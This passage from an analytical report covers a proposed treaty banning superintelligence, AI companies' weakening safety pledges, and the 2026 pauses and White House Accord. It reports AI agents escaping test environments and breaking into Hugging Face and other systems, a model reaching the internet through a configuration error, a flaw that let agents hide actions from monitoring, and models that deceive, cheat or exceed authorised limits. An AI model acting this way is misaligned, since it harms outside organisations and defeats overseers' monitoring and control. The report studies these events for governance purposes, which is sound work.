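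The book version would also restrict all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and monitor the whereabouts of researchers who had worked in restricted fields. The paper's version would restrict research into other kinds of AI only if it brought superintelligence materially closer. It would track researchers' employment but not their movements, and would explicitly permit work on applications such as drug discovery. Someone would still have to decide how to treat a better training method for drug-discovery models that also worked on chatbots.

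Checking compliance would depend mostly on monitoring people. The paper estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial to frontier models. American and Chinese officials could interview them and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a small group with a new idea might need only ordinary computers to develop it. Scher calls verifying research bans one of the plan's weak points.

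The precedents are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is compatible with free speech. The United States also controlled the export of cryptography as a munition until 1996, but strong cryptography spread anyway.

### Countries that stay out or leave

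MIRI concedes that a single reckless country outside the treaty could make everyone else's sacrifice pointless. Parties would therefore normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them, and the chips non-members already have would gradually wear out. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI chips.

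Members would get access to shared computing clusters, and poorer members would get help with costs. Outsiders would face bans on their AI services. MIRI would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile countries, offer them paid work in safer fields, and warn them that they could be arrested for continuing prohibited research abroad. The ozone treaty also combined help for members with trade bans on outsiders, but it never threatened military strikes.

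A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year it would have to surrender or disable every large chip cluster on its territory, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. After it left, the remaining parties could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. For the United States, leaving would mean giving up most of its AI industry. Congress would probably not agree to this in advance, and a president who wanted to leave would probably not honour it.

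The paper acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the NPT. It suggests that the United States and China could install switches that would let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Such a switch would work even against an uncooperative government, but it would also let a rival or a hacker shut down a country's AI services during a crisis.

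A government that wanted to move quickly could expel the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s, it would pass 10²⁴ operations the same day and, on the paper's assumptions, 10²⁶ within two weeks. The paper also considers closing the chip factories and decommissioning existing chips, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. But that would also end most of today's AI services, and the paper instead relies on inspectors and the hope that governments would react fast enough.

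### Accusations and "protective actions"

Suppose Chinese intelligence concludes that an American air base contains an undeclared data centre with 5,000 H100s. Under Article XI, China reports this to the United States and the council. The United States must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. That is fast for diplomacy, but a training run on 5,000 H100s would pass the limit in less than two and a half days.

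If the explanation is unconvincing, China can ask for an inspection. The council can also demand extra monitoring, require the United States to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Under the paper's rules, the United States could veto all of this.

China could then turn to Article XII, which lets any party with "credible evidence" take protective actions on its own. Except in an emergency, it must first try other measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the building. It must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat has ended. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties agree not to treat a proper protective action as aggression.

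An American president whose air base has just been bombed is unlikely to trust this last promise. The council reviews each action afterwards, but in the paper's version China could veto any finding against itself. The paper's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of the targeted countries had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen between the United States and China.

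The accusation might also be wrong. The 5,000 chips could be simulating missile flights, which the Pentagon would not want to show to Chinese inspectors. Article VII allows sensitive sites fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring, but automatic monitoring is the least ready part of verification. The Pentagon would have to reveal secrets, switch off the chips or remain under suspicion. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. The draft does not specify how strong the evidence must be to justify an attack.

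Attacking countries that have not joined the treaty raises a further legal problem, since they have not agreed to Article XII. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 recognises this right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

Scher and his colleagues reply that states will act against a threat to their survival regardless of a treaty's terms. They argue that explicit rules make the threat of such action clearer to potential violators and allow the treaty to forbid abuses. MIRI adds that inspections, dispute procedures and an orderly exit give frightened governments other options to try before using force. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the paper, compares the plan to a defensive military alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat.

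The first reply is fair, since the countries that bombed Iran didn't need a treaty to authorize it. But a government that wanted to attack a rival could also use Article XII as an excuse. The comparison with an alliance holds only if the United States and China both fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

### Whether to ban it at all

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Developers cannot read a trained model's goals or motives, and current models sometimes deceive users or exploit loopholes despite developers' efforts to prevent it. If a superintelligence had the same faults, people might have no chance to correct them. Miotti's article adds that a ban will get harder to monitor over time.

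The paper argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty. In a 2023 survey it cites, 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower figure, which weakens the claim that disaster is likely, but even a 2% chance of extinction would be far more than governments accept from a nuclear power station.

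Whether the treaty could hold also depends on how strongly governments believe in the danger. Scher points out that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder too. If both governments believed this, neither would have much reason to cheat, and modest inspections would be enough. If one of them thought it could keep control, it would see superintelligence as an enormous advantage and have a strong reason to cheat, so inspectors would have to detect almost every violation.

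Critics worry about who would hold power under the treaty. The paper concedes that governments could misuse the treaty's central data centres and lists of researchers, but replies that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That risk is a good reason to want some limit, but it doesn't justify giving two governments a veto over medium-sized training runs everywhere, and the book version shows that the treaty could work without one.

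The ban would also deprive people of large benefits. They could keep today's models and develop specialised ones, but they might wait decades for better general-purpose AI, including any that would have helped to cure diseases. The paper accepts this and says a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but still be too short. Its conditions for lifting the ban include a years-long record of success in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Because the council must agree to lift the ban, either the United States or China could keep it in place indefinitely.

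Critics who call the plan unenforceable have a stronger case now than when MIRI wrote it. The draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem capable enough to do much damage or greatly speed up AI research. Scher said at the time that the cutoff would have to change once someone had trained a dangerous model. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The treaty's training limits would not restrict Mythos, because its training is finished. To control it, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask it to do, which MIRI warns would be more invasive than monitoring training.

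## Company safety pledges from 2023 to early 2026

A developer can promise to put safety first without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic, which made the best-known promise of this kind, hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. One company would adopt a strict policy, others would copy it, and governments would eventually turn it into law. If this worked reliably, a treaty would be much less urgent.

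The race model offers some support for the idea. In the earlier example of two equal teams (μ = 1 and e = 1), if one team could bind itself to full safety, the other would raise its safety level from 0.5 to 0.82. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to about 12%. The careful team would win only a third of the time, but it would be better off because none of its wins would end in disaster. However, this works only if the rival believes the promise, and once the rival has moved to 0.82, the careful team would gain by breaking its promise.

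It is hard to tell whether one company's caution has influenced another. Two companies may publish similar policies because the same government asked them to, and a company may copy an easy safeguard that it would have adopted anyway. The evidence would be better if a company delayed a release to match a rival's safeguard that no government had requested.

### Seoul and the spread of safety frameworks

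Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever a model required stronger safeguards than the company had in place, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

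Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to set a warning level at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be a third below the dangerous level. This margin works only if someone knows roughly where the danger begins. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced it with a looser requirement, because the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure.

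OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for its policy, and it may well be, but others were also encouraging companies to make such commitments. Anthropic and other companies had already made safety promises to the White House in July 2023, and Anthropic wrote its policy with advice from ARC Evals, a research group that was developing the general idea behind these frameworks. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a few days before a summit in Seoul at which governments asked companies for such frameworks.

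At that summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government organised the commitments with South Korea. The first 16 companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, along with South Korea's Samsung and Naver and China's Zhipu.ai.

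Each company promised to publish a framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that threshold. If no safeguard could do this, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*).

Taken literally, this commitment puts safety ahead of competitive speed. If the developer with the three-month fault had signed, and its framework treated help with a virus as an intolerable risk, it would have to wait even if its rival gained. But each company sets its own limit, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether its model has exceeded it. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the text as a private-sector proposal that nobody has enacted.

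An earlier pledge had already given some reason for doubt. At the Bletchley summit six months earlier, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The frameworks were due before the Paris summit in February 2025. By March, 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, formerly ARC Evals, was partly measuring the success of its own idea. It checked whether the newer policies contained the elements it had found in earlier ones, including a commitment to stop deployment if a dangerous capability emerges before safeguards are in place. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents,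 but Mistral and Zhipu.ai were not among the 12. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to an analysis of how Chinese companies' safety commitments mirror those made in Seoul.

### If a competitor goes ahead

In 2023 Anthropic wrote in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not justify the same risk from its models. It allowed one exception, an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic said it would loosen its safeguards only after consulting governments.

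Within two years, all three leading developers had given themselves more room. The relevant clauses appear in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*:

| Developer and date | What it may do if others lack similar safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Keep its safeguards, except in an extreme emergency | Consult governments and explain the case publicly as far as possible |
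| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Decide not to adopt some of its own protocols | None specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower its safeguards for the capability in question | Confirm the facts, announce the change, stay safer than the competitor, and not meaningfully raise overall risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

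OpenAI's clause is the most careful of the three from 2025. It requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information to prove it. But that standard is easy to meet if the other developer has almost no safeguards. In that case, the condition about overall risk matters most, and OpenAI would judge whether it had met that condition.

Anthropic reasoned in 2025 that the extra risk from its own model would be small if another company had already created a serious danger. This reasoning can be correct and still lead to a bad result. Suppose five developers each have a model that would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic. If four have released theirs, the fifth raises the chance only from 4% to 5%. Each developer can make the same argument if it expects the other four to release theirs, but together they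 could avoid the whole 5% by holding back.

OpenAI also promised stronger safeguards during development for models at its highest risk level, "Critical", and expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026 when it said that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

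### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

The original pledge to pause stayed in Anthropic's policy until 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced it, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

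Anthropic promises some safeguards regardless of what its competitors do. If a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known type of biological weapon, the company promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones. The existing protections include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. This promise would probably cover the fault in the running example. Anthropic had already paid for these protections, so keeping them was relatively cheap.

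The biggest change concerns "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead", which the policy does not define. If every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

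Anthropic makes no promise to delay when a competitor close behind is careless, or when outsiders cannot tell how careful that competitor is. Putting safety first would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in this situation. Suppose the developer in the example had a highly capable model that needed a three-month repair, while a careless rival was two months behind. Under this policy, the developer could release the model without breaking any promise to delay.

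In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other circumstances, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it added that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Outsiders would have trouble showing that Anthropic had not strongly considered a pause.

Version 3.0 does better on transparency. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks their benefits justify the risk. If it relies on the argument that other companies have already made the world dangerous, it must compare its safeguards with theirs. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors, must also approve the report.

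If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see an almost complete version and comment publicly. This is fairly close to an inspection, except that Anthropic selects the reviewer and the reviewer's criticism cannot stop a release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve reviewers and request reviews, which partly addresses the problem of Anthropic selecting its own reviewer.

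### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main reason was that one company's restraint does little if others continue. It argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It also found its own thresholds harder to apply than it had expected.

Biology is the best example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, the kind of evidence Righetti wants regulators to collect, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

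The strongest safeguards may also be more than any company can achieve alone. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined a security level meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. It judges this level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by making its future safety levels easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose and admitted the problem instead.

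Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. People had nevertheless got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

He is right about the text, at least by 2025, but that impression was useful. In the race model, a team's caution influences its rival only if the rival expects that caution to last. A competitor that read the 2025 footnote would have known that Anthropic might weaken its safeguards as soon as the competitor weakened its own. The competitor might still copy a good safety test, but it had little reason to make its own plans less risky in response.

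The timing also weakens Anthropic's case. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead, had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the pledge before finding out how much a pause would hurt it or whether anyone would follow. A one-month pause in which competitors overtook Anthropic would have been much better evidence for the new policy.

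Anthropic had also narrowed the policy before. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied the safeguards that include its standard against model theft, it excluded sophisticated insiders from that standard. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, rather than from the few employees who might be able to steal it. That may well be correct, but Anthropic only had to persuade its own board, after consulting the Trust. An outside regulator would have had to accept the argument before the rule changed.

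### Companies that judge themselves

A company that writes its own safety pledge also interprets it. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's framework. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to add the safeguards the framework required against a model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said the model had not shown that ability, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

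OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but no independent body had to settle the question before the release. California's law, which had taken effect the month before, makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. A court could therefore have to decide such a dispute, though probably long after customers had started using the model.

Who decides inside the company also matters. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final judgement on safeguards to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Readers commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post about the October 2024 revision, had already complained that the limits were getting vaguer and that a chief executive has an incentive to release models. Even an honest executive could make the wrong decision, particularly when test results are ambiguous and a competitor is about to launch.

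Outside groups publish safety rankings to supply some of the pressure that companies otherwise lack. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that in 2023 called for a pause in large AI experiments, publishes an AI Safety Index. Its staff collect public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of experts then grades each company. In July 2025 the panel used 33 indicators in areas such as current harms, safety frameworks and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI received Ds, while DeepSeek and Zhipu.ai failed. No company received more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster.

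Several grades had risen since the first index in December 2024, including Meta's, which went from an F to a D. But Meta had also published its safety framework in the meantime, as it had promised in Seoul, so its improvement can't be attributed to the ranking alone. The institute also changed its method between editions.

A company can improve its ranking by publishing documents, without holding back a product. Rankings seem much less able to stop a company from dropping a promise that could hold back its products. Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause seven months after receiving the best grade. A lower grade might have embarrassed it, but it could still expect to rank above companies that had never made such a pledge.

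### What the pledges achieved, and what a treaty would change

The pledges produced safeguards as well as documents. Anthropic developed better classifiers to meet its own standard and put its new biological protections into use in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. It says that some other companies, including OpenAI with GPT-5, then added similar classifiers. This is probably the best evidence for a race to the top, because classifiers cost money to run and sometimes annoy legitimate customers. It is not conclusive, since OpenAI's own framework already required safeguards for models with dangerous biological capabilities.

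In August 2026 OpenAI made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, although it requires roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI did this after one of its own models had broken into another company's systems. That accident seems to have influenced OpenAI more than any competitor's good example did.

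None of this shows that companies would disobey a binding rule, since every company could rewrite its own promise and most could point to a competitor that had promised less. A treaty would remove much of that excuse. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. Its promise to match competitors that have contained the risk resembles a treaty obligation, but it takes effect only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them, which inspectors could provide.

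A treaty might also make some safeguards cheaper. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their most capable models against the strongest attackers that no credible safety regime restrains. If China joined such a regime, American developers would no longer have to guard their models against it. This recommendation seems too trusting, because a government could obey the limits on training and still steal a competitor's model to save money. American developers would be unwise to relax their safeguards until inspectors had watched Chinese laboratories for some time.

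Even if a public institute made the rules, it would face the same ambiguous biology tests as Anthropic, and new models would also arrive before its trials ended. Anthropic sensibly added the safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. The conditional treaty could adopt the same rule when its institutes cannot tell whether a model is safe. Anthropic's experience shows that a company can tolerate this rule when the safeguard is a classifier, but it provides no evidence about a safeguard that takes three months to build while a competitor catches up.

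## The pauses of 2026 and the White House Accord

In 2026 several developers stopped some of their work after their own AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models. It has now reported four cases, all involving models that reached the internet from test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

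The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Anthropic's chief executive pointed out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). That makes the aftermath a rather favourable test of voluntary restraint. The danger was also public and embarrassing, and most of the repairs took little time.

### What stopped, and for how long

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for models it was preparing to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI made both decisions itself. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after the largest run restarted.

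Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused training in its riskier simulated environments. It described these steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and released a new model, Fable 5.1, the next day. The halt applied to the kind of work that had gone wrong, and the rest of the company evidently carried on.

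OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the work OpenAI later resumed was reinforcement learning and internal use, so customers seem to have kept their access.

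OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, after 11 days, but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. Some succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found and barred internet access before it resumed training.

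So the pause achieved something, but no outsider could tell whether 11 days was enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported further weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but The Straits Times noted that the groups had not verified this.

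OpenAI has not published what the pause cost. If 100,000 chips had sat idle at $2 per chip per hour, the figures used in the earlier example of a treaty halting a training run, 11 days would have cost about $53 million. The real cost could be higher, because OpenAI may have more chips than that, or lower, because it used some of them for the break-out tests.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the case most like the developer with the three-month fault. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because in internal tests it had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI may not have been entirely free to choose, given the Trump administration's instruction to withhold new models until officials had cleared them. It also had GPT-6 Astra, less than a month old, to sell.

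OpenAI's competitors did not wait for it. According to Reuters, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the second pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended.

### Calls for a slower pace

Before any of this became public, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In June he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his 12 September essay, he argued that developers must also improve their models more slowly. He linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name by employees of AI companies.

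He gave two reasons. One was that AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, so progress has sped up sharply since about the summer. The other was Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from their faults. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those behaviors. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk; OpenAI's second pause gained 11 days.

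His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training.

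OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Musk then said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test inside OpenAI.

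Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed more openly. On 15 September, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, he implied that AI companies did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He would have a point if every developer were that careful, but by the logic of Fudenberg and Koh's race model, one large company that kept racing could undo an agreement among the others.

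Amodei's own position also attracted suspicion. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company gains from a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind it. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but thought this was a poor reason to let the competitors write the rules.

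### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). A tester who has only the model also cannot see whether the company's monitoring covers everything or how its managers respond to warnings. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the dates support it.

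On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR staff were working inside the company. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly like that of Anthropic's own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, although the company may remove information such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

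Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they examine. Accenture is an odd choice by that standard, since it also earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's models.

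OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to agreed material, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and separately test the company's monitoring. Transluce, another evaluator, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of them (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

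The publication rules matter as much as the access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning about the virus fault, and no document records it. OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it, but Apollo could then tell readers that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

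Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed all four choices in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He worries that OpenAI is retreating from that pledge, though he hopes the pilot is a step towards it.

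Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators have less power, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority that can restrict the bank's business. METR's six employees can find a dangerous fault at Anthropic and write about it, but they cannot order anyone to fix it. A treaty could give embedded evaluators with the same access a regulator to report to.

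### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The second of Amodei's steps would need competitors to agree on limits. He calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and expects them to need government support. Competition law is the obvious difficulty. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to postpone their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court could well see that as the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

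A safety motive may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangers the public. The court answered, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

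Regulators have also acted against rivals for slowing a technology down together. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. AI developers who slowed down together would be holding back a dangerous product rather than a cleaner one, but they would be asking the regulator to take their word that it was dangerous.

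Rivals can still do a good deal. Each can pause alone. They can usually share safety research and work on common tests, as long as they don't use this as a cover for fixing prices or release dates. American law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition.

Embedded evaluators might make an agreement less necessary. American law generally allows a company to watch its competitors and respond to what they do, as long as they have not made a deal. If METR reported that two developers were both taking time over their repairs, each could separately decide to continue. This is close to how mutual pacing works in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the companies would have to be careful about announcing their decisions, because American regulators sometimes treat a public offer to compete less as an invitation to collude.

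A government can remove most of the problem. Under the Defense Production Act, the American government can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and give the participants a legal defence against competition claims. It did so in 2020 to help companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A statute requiring all developers to wait would be simpler, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with a rival. A treaty that worked through national statutes would have the same advantage.

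### Four layers of control

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The text fills a single page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quoted its main clauses. On 3 December, officials met the companies and settled some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA:

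| What each company promises | Date agreed on 3 December | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | 31 December 2026 | How quickly to fix them |
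| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire and what to show them |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What counts as fixed |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The president's signature does not exempt those meetings from competition law.

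Each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards, so an auditor that starts on January 1 might have little to audit against. The early start could be useful if auditors help raise the standards, but they might spend January only reading drafts.

Neither the Accord nor the December dates require a company to publish its auditor's findings. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government has not appointed a common auditor, and there is no single testing method. One company could hire METR and let it publish its findings, while another could hire an accounting firm to confirm that the company had followed its own procedures, and both would have kept the promise. The December deadline may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have evaluators in their offices. Meta's and xAI's choices of auditor will be more interesting.

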